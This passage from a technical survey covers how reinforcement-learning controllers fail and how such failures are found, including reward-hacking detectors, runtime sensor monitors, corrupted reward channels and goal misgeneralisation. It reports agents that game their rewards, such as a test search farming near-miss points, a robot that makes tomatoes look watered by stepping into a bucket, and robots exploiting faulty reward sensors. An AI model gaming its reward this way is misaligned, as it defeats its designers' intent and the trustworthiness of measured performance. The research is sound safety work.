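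*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) also looks for avoidable failures, by searching for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several established methods. On a fast connection with occasional data loss, for example, a learned controller called Sage sent data 94% more slowly than a conventional one. Across three controllers, the search found performance losses of 43% to 64%. Applied to safety, the same comparison could separate a crash that better braking would have prevented from an unavoidable one. It can miss a failure that the established methods share.

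Each simulated test can take tens of seconds, so *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the training log to learn a model of both the controller and its surroundings. The model predicts how a candidate test would unfold, and only the most promising candidates go to the simulator. With the same number of simulator tests, *DreamTest* found 29% more new failures than the best rival method in a parking task, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more in a driving task.

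Xu and colleagues also found that old failure records can be misleading. In the parking task, they repeated 4,547 recorded tests with the final controller. About 60% of the recorded failures (71) no longer occurred, while 20 tests that had previously passed now failed. A team relying on the old records would have worried about many problems that training had already fixed and missed some that training had introduced.

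### A search that hacked its own reward

A search algorithm that learns from a reward can also exploit it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. The search algorithm controlled a simulated worker and tried to make the robot hit the worker. A collision earned the algorithm 100 to 200 points and ended the run. At every other step in which the robot was moving, the algorithm earned up to 1 point for having the worker close to the robot.

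The worker learned to step in front of the robot, trigger its emergency stop, move away so that it restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. The small rewards for near misses added up, and the search often accumulated them instead of looking for a collision. Ending runs when the worker stayed too long in the robot's stopping zone reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Huck and colleagues then rewarded only the single riskiest moment of each run, and found no further reward hacking. The new search found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 configurations, while the original search did so in 19. It also took 19% to 61% less time. The original search had therefore missed many collisions, although it did not consistently find fewer types. No method found all nine types of collision in any configuration with a laser scanner, though some types may have been impossible in those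 configurations.

### Comparing a controller with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed a test for reward hacking that does not use the true objective. It requires a trusted controller that people have judged acceptable, though not necessarily the best. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the unknown controller several times, five in their traffic tasks and 32 in the epidemic task.
2. At regular intervals, take the state it has reached and calculate how likely each controller is to choose each action there.
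3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger formula. Identical sets have a distance of zero.
4. Combine the distances into a suspicion score by taking their average or their range.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic controller gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

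| Task and flaw in the reward | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

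Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. A team could not know beforehand which to use, because choosing the best one requires labelled examples of the failure. The figures are also imprecise. The epidemic task had six problematic controllers and seven acceptable ones, which gives 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable controller, so reversing the order of one pair changes the result by 2.4 points. Pan and colleagues left out controllers that were hard to label, which probably made detection easier.

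The method compares actions rather than consequences. It can therefore flag a controller that has found a better way to drive, and miss a harmful one whose actions differ very little from the trusted controller's at each step, as in the insulin example. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no training penalty based on differences in actions can guarantee a better true result. Their remedy compares the states that controllers reach, but they did not test it as a detector.

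Later detectors score higher, but on easier versions of the problem. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 training runs that experts had labelled. The combination found 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. But its two most useful detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which Pan and colleagues assumed nobody could measure. The combination also took between 9 and 15 runs on average to detect hacking after it began, which is quick enough in a simulator, but a real car could crash on the first of those runs.

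Most recent work on detecting reward hacking concerns language models. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) applies Pan and colleagues' idea of looking for outliers to coding systems. *RH-Detect* (2026) uses language models as the detectors. The best reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, while the weakest reaches 0.82 and flags 35% of cases with no reward hacking. These results don't apply directly to a controller, whose record may consist only of sensor readings and motor commands.

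### Monitoring readings during operation

At every step, the Kalman filter calculates a residual, which is the difference between a reading and its expected value. Engineers can set an alarm for unusually large residuals. With the figures used earlier, the residual has a standard deviation of about 1.1 m, so a sudden error of 1 m looks normal. The filter then moves its estimate towards the false readings, and the average residual shrinks by between a fifth and a quarter at each step until the residuals no longer show the error.

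A second sensor gives a better test. Suppose the difference between two distance sensors normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and one sensor then starts to read 1 m too long. If the alarm sounds whenever the difference exceeds 1.5 m, the test detects the fault after about six checks. At ten checks a second, it also gives a false alarm about every 74 seconds.

The CUSUM test does better by keeping a running total. At each check, it adds the difference, measured in standard deviations, and subtracts an allowance, here 1. It resets the total to zero if the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit, here 4. With working sensors the total tends to fall, while a 1 m bias raises it by about 1 per check. The test detects this bias after about five checks and gives a false alarm only about once in 25 minutes. But the car travels 7.5 m in five checks,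 so a bias that starts just before the last safe braking point still causes a crash.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains why tests like CUSUM are better suited to gradual faults. When a simulated robot's joints slowly stiffen, the first readings are almost the same as normal ones, so a detector that judges each reading separately finds nothing. If the readings suddenly move far outside their usual range, a detector that measures their distance from the training data catches the change almost every time. The sudden-change experiment makes detection easier, because the benchmark shifts the readings directly and does not simulate how the controller would respond.

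Detectors of the second kind are called out-of-distribution detectors, and simple ones perform well. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only the average of each run and a measure of its similarity to training runs. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives and needed about 600 times less computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing how likely a movement is forwards and in reverse had no added benefit over using the forward probability alone, which gave alarms sooner. The paper also warns that developers can tune detectors to public sets of anomalies, so a fair test needs unpublished kinds of anomaly.

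An out-of-distribution detector cannot find a difference that its input leaves out, such as the one between an ambulance and a van in the earlier blind-spot example. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead used human feedback to predict where a controller was likely to be wrong, so that it could ask for help there. This worked better than simpler methods in two simulated games. Their method relies on mistakes being linked to something the controller can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

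Another signal is disagreement among several models trained for the same job. SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a training penalty, and a monitor can use it as an alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a detector that tracks changes in the distance between the positions chosen by three controllers. This signal can miss a failure when the models all make the same mistake, as when three driving controllers that have never encountered an ambulance all keep driving.

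### Turning a score into an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold that separates normal variation from trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method called FIPER for robot controllers that draw their actions from a learned distribution:

1. Record a set of runs in which the controller succeeded.
2. At each moment of those runs, calculate one warning score from the observations and another from the actions.
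3. Set a threshold for each score so that only a chosen share of successful runs should exceed it. The threshold can change during the run, because some stages of a task naturally give higher scores.
4. During operation, calculate both scores at every step.
5. Raise an alarm only if both scores are above their thresholds.

FIPER detected 91% of failures. A version that raised an alarm when either score was too high caught all of them, but it very often raised false alarms.

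Step 3 uses conformal prediction. The surgical-robot study applies a simpler form, which sets the threshold at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs' highest scores, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. To guarantee a chance of only 1 in 1,000, engineers would need 999 successful runs. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, even harmlessly, so a new camera or a rainy day could cause many false alarms.

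Some monitors raise an alarm only after repeated evidence of failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate and requires three consecutive scores above it. On one controller, each score covers ten steps of the robot's movement, so this rule delays the alarm by 20 steps.

Warning time is harder to compare than accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector that raised an alarm immediately on every run would have an excellent detection time but would be useless. Many studies measure how long after a failure begins the alarm is raised, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor, Sentinel, detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict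 them. *FailureSpot* (2026) records when each failure starts and when a robot recovers by itself, because some runs go wrong briefly and still succeed.

On the wet road, residuals cannot warn the 19 m controller in time, because the readings look normal until the car brakes.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy checks, and one check in 10,000 has a fault. In a million checks there are 100 faults, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms in 1% of the other 999,900 checks, or 9,999 times. The share of alarms that are correct is

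95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

With ten checks a second and a 1% false-alarm rate, the driver would hear a false alarm about every ten seconds. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% for about half the alarms to be correct.

Requiring two alarms in a row would achieve nearly the same result if each check were independent and the faults lasted long enough. But real errors often persist across checks. Glare that confuses one camera image will probably confuse the next, so the second alarm adds much less information than an independent check would.

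Alarms from Shihab and colleagues' detectors would also be less reliable if hacking were rarer. Experts found hacking in 21.3% of the labelled runs, and the reported results imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of the runs without hacking. If only 1% of runs involved hacking, about 12% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 78% in the labelled runs.

### Does an alarm help without a safe fallback?

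Before deployment, engineers can always respond to a detected failure by not installing the controller. The value of an alarm during operation is disputed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* describes alarms as a way to defer to a person, stop or switch to a backup controller, but not as a guarantee of safety by themselves. A car can often stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot may fall if its motors freeze. If an insulin pump switches off, the patient's glucose rises. A sceptic can fairly argue that the money for a monitor would be better spent on a larger safety margin.

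An early alarm can make a fallback possible that would not exist later. For example, a car that slows down early can stop in a shorter distance. Hè and colleagues provide some evidence that a limited response can help. They turned the failures found in their search into simple rules that detect a risky state and adjust the controller's action in the direction that worked for an established method. The rules reduced the worst losses by 79% to 85% in the first round and left normal performance intact. This worked because the search counted a result as a failure only if a known method had done better, so a better action was always available.

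Whether to obey an alarm also depends on how dangerous the fallback is. In the example above, 0.94% of alarms are real. If ignoring a real fault always causes a crash, obeying every alarm is safer as long as the fallback causes a crash less than 0.94% of the time. Slowing gently on an empty road probably meets that condition, but emergency braking in dense traffic might not. A monitor can therefore reduce crashes even if about 99% of its alarms are false, provided that people leave it switched on.

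People may not respond to a warning in time to prevent harm. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore real ones. A human fallback is also slow. The simulations of ACAS X allowed pilots five seconds to respond to a first warning, and a car at 15 m/s travels 75 m in that time.

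## What happens when the three faults combine?

A poor reward, a biased sensor and a wet road can all affect the 19 m controller at once, but most experiments introduce one fault at a time. Sim2Signal (Al Rafi et al.) combined several sensor faults in some tests but left combinations across different parts of the control loop to future work.

### Two ways to classify a failure

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small grid worlds with two scores. The learning algorithm receives the reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. If the two scores are the same and the controller still fails, the paper calls this a robustness problem. If the scores differ, it is a specification problem. By these definitions, a missing reward term is a specification problem and a wet road is a robustness problem.

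Research on moving controllers out of simulators classifies failures differently. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by which part of the decision process changed: the observation, the action, the transition or the reward. Each part has its own remedies, and the paper treats the reward like the other three.

The two schemes lead to different priorities for repair. Leike and colleagues argue that a learner has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because doing so earns more reward, but that a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. They therefore suggest addressing specification first. Under the other scheme, engineers find and repair the part that changed.

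The argument for putting specification first is weaker once learning stops. A car that kept learning on wet roads would lose points for each collision and start to brake earlier, but most installed controllers no longer learn. In one of the grid worlds, the reward was correct, but a bridge over lava moved by one cell after training, when the controllers could no longer learn from that reward. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, yet controllers from two standard algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the changed world, and some went straight into the lava.

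The reward is also harder to measure than the other three parts. Al Rafi and colleagues' training simulator could not calculate the true objective, so they had to train a reference controller directly on that objective in the second simulator and measure how far the other controllers fell short of it. On a real road, engineers would rarely have such a reference.

### A faulty sensor that feeds the reward

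Some failures fit both schemes awkwardly. In another of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, a robot waters tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. If it steps into a bucket, every tomato looks watered, and both algorithms learned to do this instead of watering them. The error is in the observation, but Leike and colleagues class the failure as a specification problem because the reward depends on the observation.

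The same thing can happen to a car. Suppose a team trains one on a test track and deducts points whenever it stops less than 2 m from an obstacle. A roadside sensor measures the gap but reads 1 m too long. The car's own sensors are accurate, so it learns to stop 1 m away, which the roadside sensor records as 2 m. Repairing the roadside sensor afterwards would not change what the car has learned, so the team would have to retrain it.

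Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add this kind of error to the Markov decision process:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The corruption function C_s, which turns the true reward in state s into the reward the agent observes, can be different in every state. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. Ordinary noise is less of a problem, because errors that average zero in every state cancel out over many runs. An error that always inflates the reward in the shower does not cancel out, so training leads the robot there.

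Everitt and colleagues proved that no learning method can solve this problem without some assumption about the errors. Suppose the robot can bake or stand in the shower, and consider two possible worlds. In one, baking is truly worth 0.9 and the shower 0.1. In the other, the values are reversed. With suitable corruption functions, both worlds produce exactly the same observed rewards, so the robot must behave the same way in both. If it bakes for a share p of the time, its shortfall from the best possible true reward is

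0.8 × (1 − p) in the first world and 0.8 × p in the second

The two shortfalls add up to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall. If any corruption is possible, every world has a mirror image of this kind, so no method can reduce the worst-case shortfall by more than half.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a controller can do almost as badly as possible even if it assumes that only a few states are corrupt, treats the observed reward as evidence, and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. This can happen because its data may never be enough to identify which states are corrupt.

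### Independent sources of reward information

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a controller learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider learners that can also get information about a state from other states. For example, the household robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

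The robot needs only one report if it comes from a place known to be free of errors. Otherwise it can take a majority vote. If at most q places give false reports, reports from 2q + 1 places are enough, because at least q + 1 of them are correct and agree. If one place may be wrong, the robot therefore needs reports from three. On the test track, a second sensor would reveal an error in the measured gap, and a third would show which sensor was wrong.

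As with any group of sensors, the vote fails if the sources share an error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fits sensor faults better than human misjudgements, because a person may misjudge a situation no matter where the robot is when it asks.

If no second source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among states with a high observed reward instead of always choosing the highest. Suppose 200 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and no more than ten of them are corrupt. A random choice among the 200 picks an uncorrupted state at least 95% of the time, so the expected true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and the controller can stay in whichever state it chooses, which a moving car usually can't. They also give a more general version, but describe it as unsuitable for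 practical use.

### Corrupted rewards in simulated robots

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested corrupted rewards on three simulated robots. A four-legged "ant" earned reward for moving forward, but hitting the ground hard at high speed added ten times the contact force to its reward, an error that a saturated motion sensor might cause. A running robot gained false reward when its front end dropped close to the ground at speed. A robot arm gained 50 points for holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps, as if it were pressing a hidden button.

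Ordinary training learned to collect the false rewards. In the ant's case, true performance fell below that of a reference controller trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues' remedy relies on data from early random movements, which rarely trigger the fault:

1. Train a model to predict the reward from those early data.
2. When a new experience brings a reward that differs clearly from the prediction, train two temporary copies of the controller, one with that experience and one without.
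3. Score both copies with the current reward model.
4. Discard the experience if including it lowers the score.

Over ten training runs per task, this performed about as well as the reference controller on all three robots, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Freezing the reward model after the early phase and training the controller only on the model's predictions was simpler and also matched the reference on the robots. In one of the ten ant runs, however, the controller exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed.

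Both remedies use the early data as a second source of reward information, and the tomato world shows how much they depend on it. The method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues scored the copies with a model of the world that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

A small test also combined two faults. It used a grid world with a flawed reward and changed the surroundings after the reward model was fitted, either by displaying ten supervisors instead of one or by removing two walls. The method then became less reliable at rejecting harmful experiences. The extra supervisors were a purely visual change, but they made the model's predictions much less accurate. The mismatch therefore weakened the defence against the flawed reward. The robot tests leave out another likely combination, because their simulated sensor faults only added to the reward. A real faulty motion sensor would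 probably also mislead the controller about its own speed.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

A controller can also behave as if it had a bad reward even when its reward was correct throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a controller on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the character usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

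*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. With the coin in random places, the trained character collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lay on the route, but the trained character made no attempt to reach it and continued past it.

A driving simulator could produce the same fault. Suppose every simulated stop sign has a white line painted on the road beside it. A car rewarded correctly for stopping at signs could learn to stop at lines instead, and would then drive past a real sign where the paint had worn away. The car needs training in which signs and lines appear separately, and rewriting the reward would not help.

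*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) classes this as an especially harmful kind of robustness failure. It describes a simulated agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the team turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner competently and kept losing points.

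Variety in training helps if it distinguishes the intended goal from the accidental one. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a smaller share may not be enough. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the goals, a controller that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce that controller.

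In two of the three maze tasks, controllers trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. Training worked better when it concentrated on levels where the controller fell furthest short of the best possible score. In one of the harder tasks, every version of this method taught the right goal when 1% of the levels separated the goals. In another, a version that estimated the best possible score poorly did worse than domain randomisation. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels it selects. If the reward is wrong there, the extra training would reinforce the mistake.

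### Repairs that leave or worsen another fault

A higher collision penalty would not protect the 19 m controller on a wet road, because the controller never collides in the simulator. A safety filter would not help with a biased sensor either if it relied on the same readings and did not allow for the error.

Repairing one fault can also increase the harm from another. The car at the blocked junction crashes on 2% of trips because its crash penalty is too low. If a camera fault makes it stop unnecessarily on 30% of its approaches, its crash rate falls to 0.7 × 2%, or 1.4%. Replacing the camera, or using robust training that removed the effect of the fault, would raise the crash rate back to 2%, because the car would follow its bad reward more reliably. Pan and colleagues saw a milder case in their epidemic task, where more accurate information slightly lowered the true reward.

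Both examples give a reason to check the objective before making a controller more dependable, though not to keep a faulty camera. They support Leike and colleagues' order of priority, even for controllers that have stopped learning.

### Finding the cause of an accident

An investigator can look for the cause by replacing one component at a time:

1. Recreate the accident in a simulator with the measured sensor error and the real road conditions, and adjust it until the simulated crash matches the real one.
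2. Remove the sensor error and run the simulation again.
3. Restore the sensor error, replace the road and brakes with those from the training simulator, and run it again.
4. Restore the real road and brakes, and replace the controller with one trained on a corrected reward.

Retraining varies by chance, so the investigator should train several controllers on the old reward and several on the new one.

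The table applies this to three versions of the braking example. The corrected reward penalises stopping less than 2 m from the obstacle, so the retrained controller brakes when the reading falls to 20.75 m.

| Faults | Nothing replaced | Sensor replaced | Road and brakes replaced | Controller retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.2 m too long, brakes 1% weaker | Hits at 1.3 m/s | Stops 6 cm short | Stops 5 cm short | Stops 1.6 m short |
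| Reads 1 m too long, road allows 5 m/s² | Hits at 6.7 m/s | Hits at 5.9 m/s | Hits at 3.0 m/s | Hits at 5.2 m/s |
| Reads 1 m too short, brakes 5% weaker | Stops 26 cm short | Hits at 2.9 m/s | Stops 1.25 m short | Stops 2.0 m short |

With the small faults in the top row, replacing any one component prevents the crash, so an investigator who stopped after one successful test would blame whichever component they replaced first. With the larger faults in the middle row, replacing only one component doesn't prevent the crash, so the investigator might wrongly clear all three. In the bottom row, the two faults cancel out, so repairing the sensor would cause a crash.

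The investigator should therefore also work in the other direction, starting with the training simulator and adding one fault at a time, as Al Rafi and colleagues did in Sim2Signal. In the middle row, this would show that the sensor error and the wet road are each enough to cause a crash. Three components give only eight combinations, so testing them all is practical.

A controller's score on its training reward can help distinguish a bad reward from a wrongly learned goal. Langosco and colleagues point out that a controller with a bad reward scores well on that reward while misbehaving, whereas one that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly. The investigator has to average the score over many runs, because a single run can mislead. At the blocked junction, a trip that ends in a crash scores −95, but driving on still scores more on average than stopping, which suggests that the reward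 is at fault. A car that drives past stop signs with no painted line would lose points on average, which suggests that it learned the wrong goal.

An investigator can find out which goal a controller has learned by separating features that always appeared together in training. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by letting the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The character kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the controller had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The equivalent test for the car would present signs and lines separately.

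These tests need a record of the true state that does not come from the suspect sensor. A collision provides one, because the true distance at contact is zero. If the sensor logged 1 m at that moment, it was reading 1 m too long, but its error may have been different when the car began to brake.
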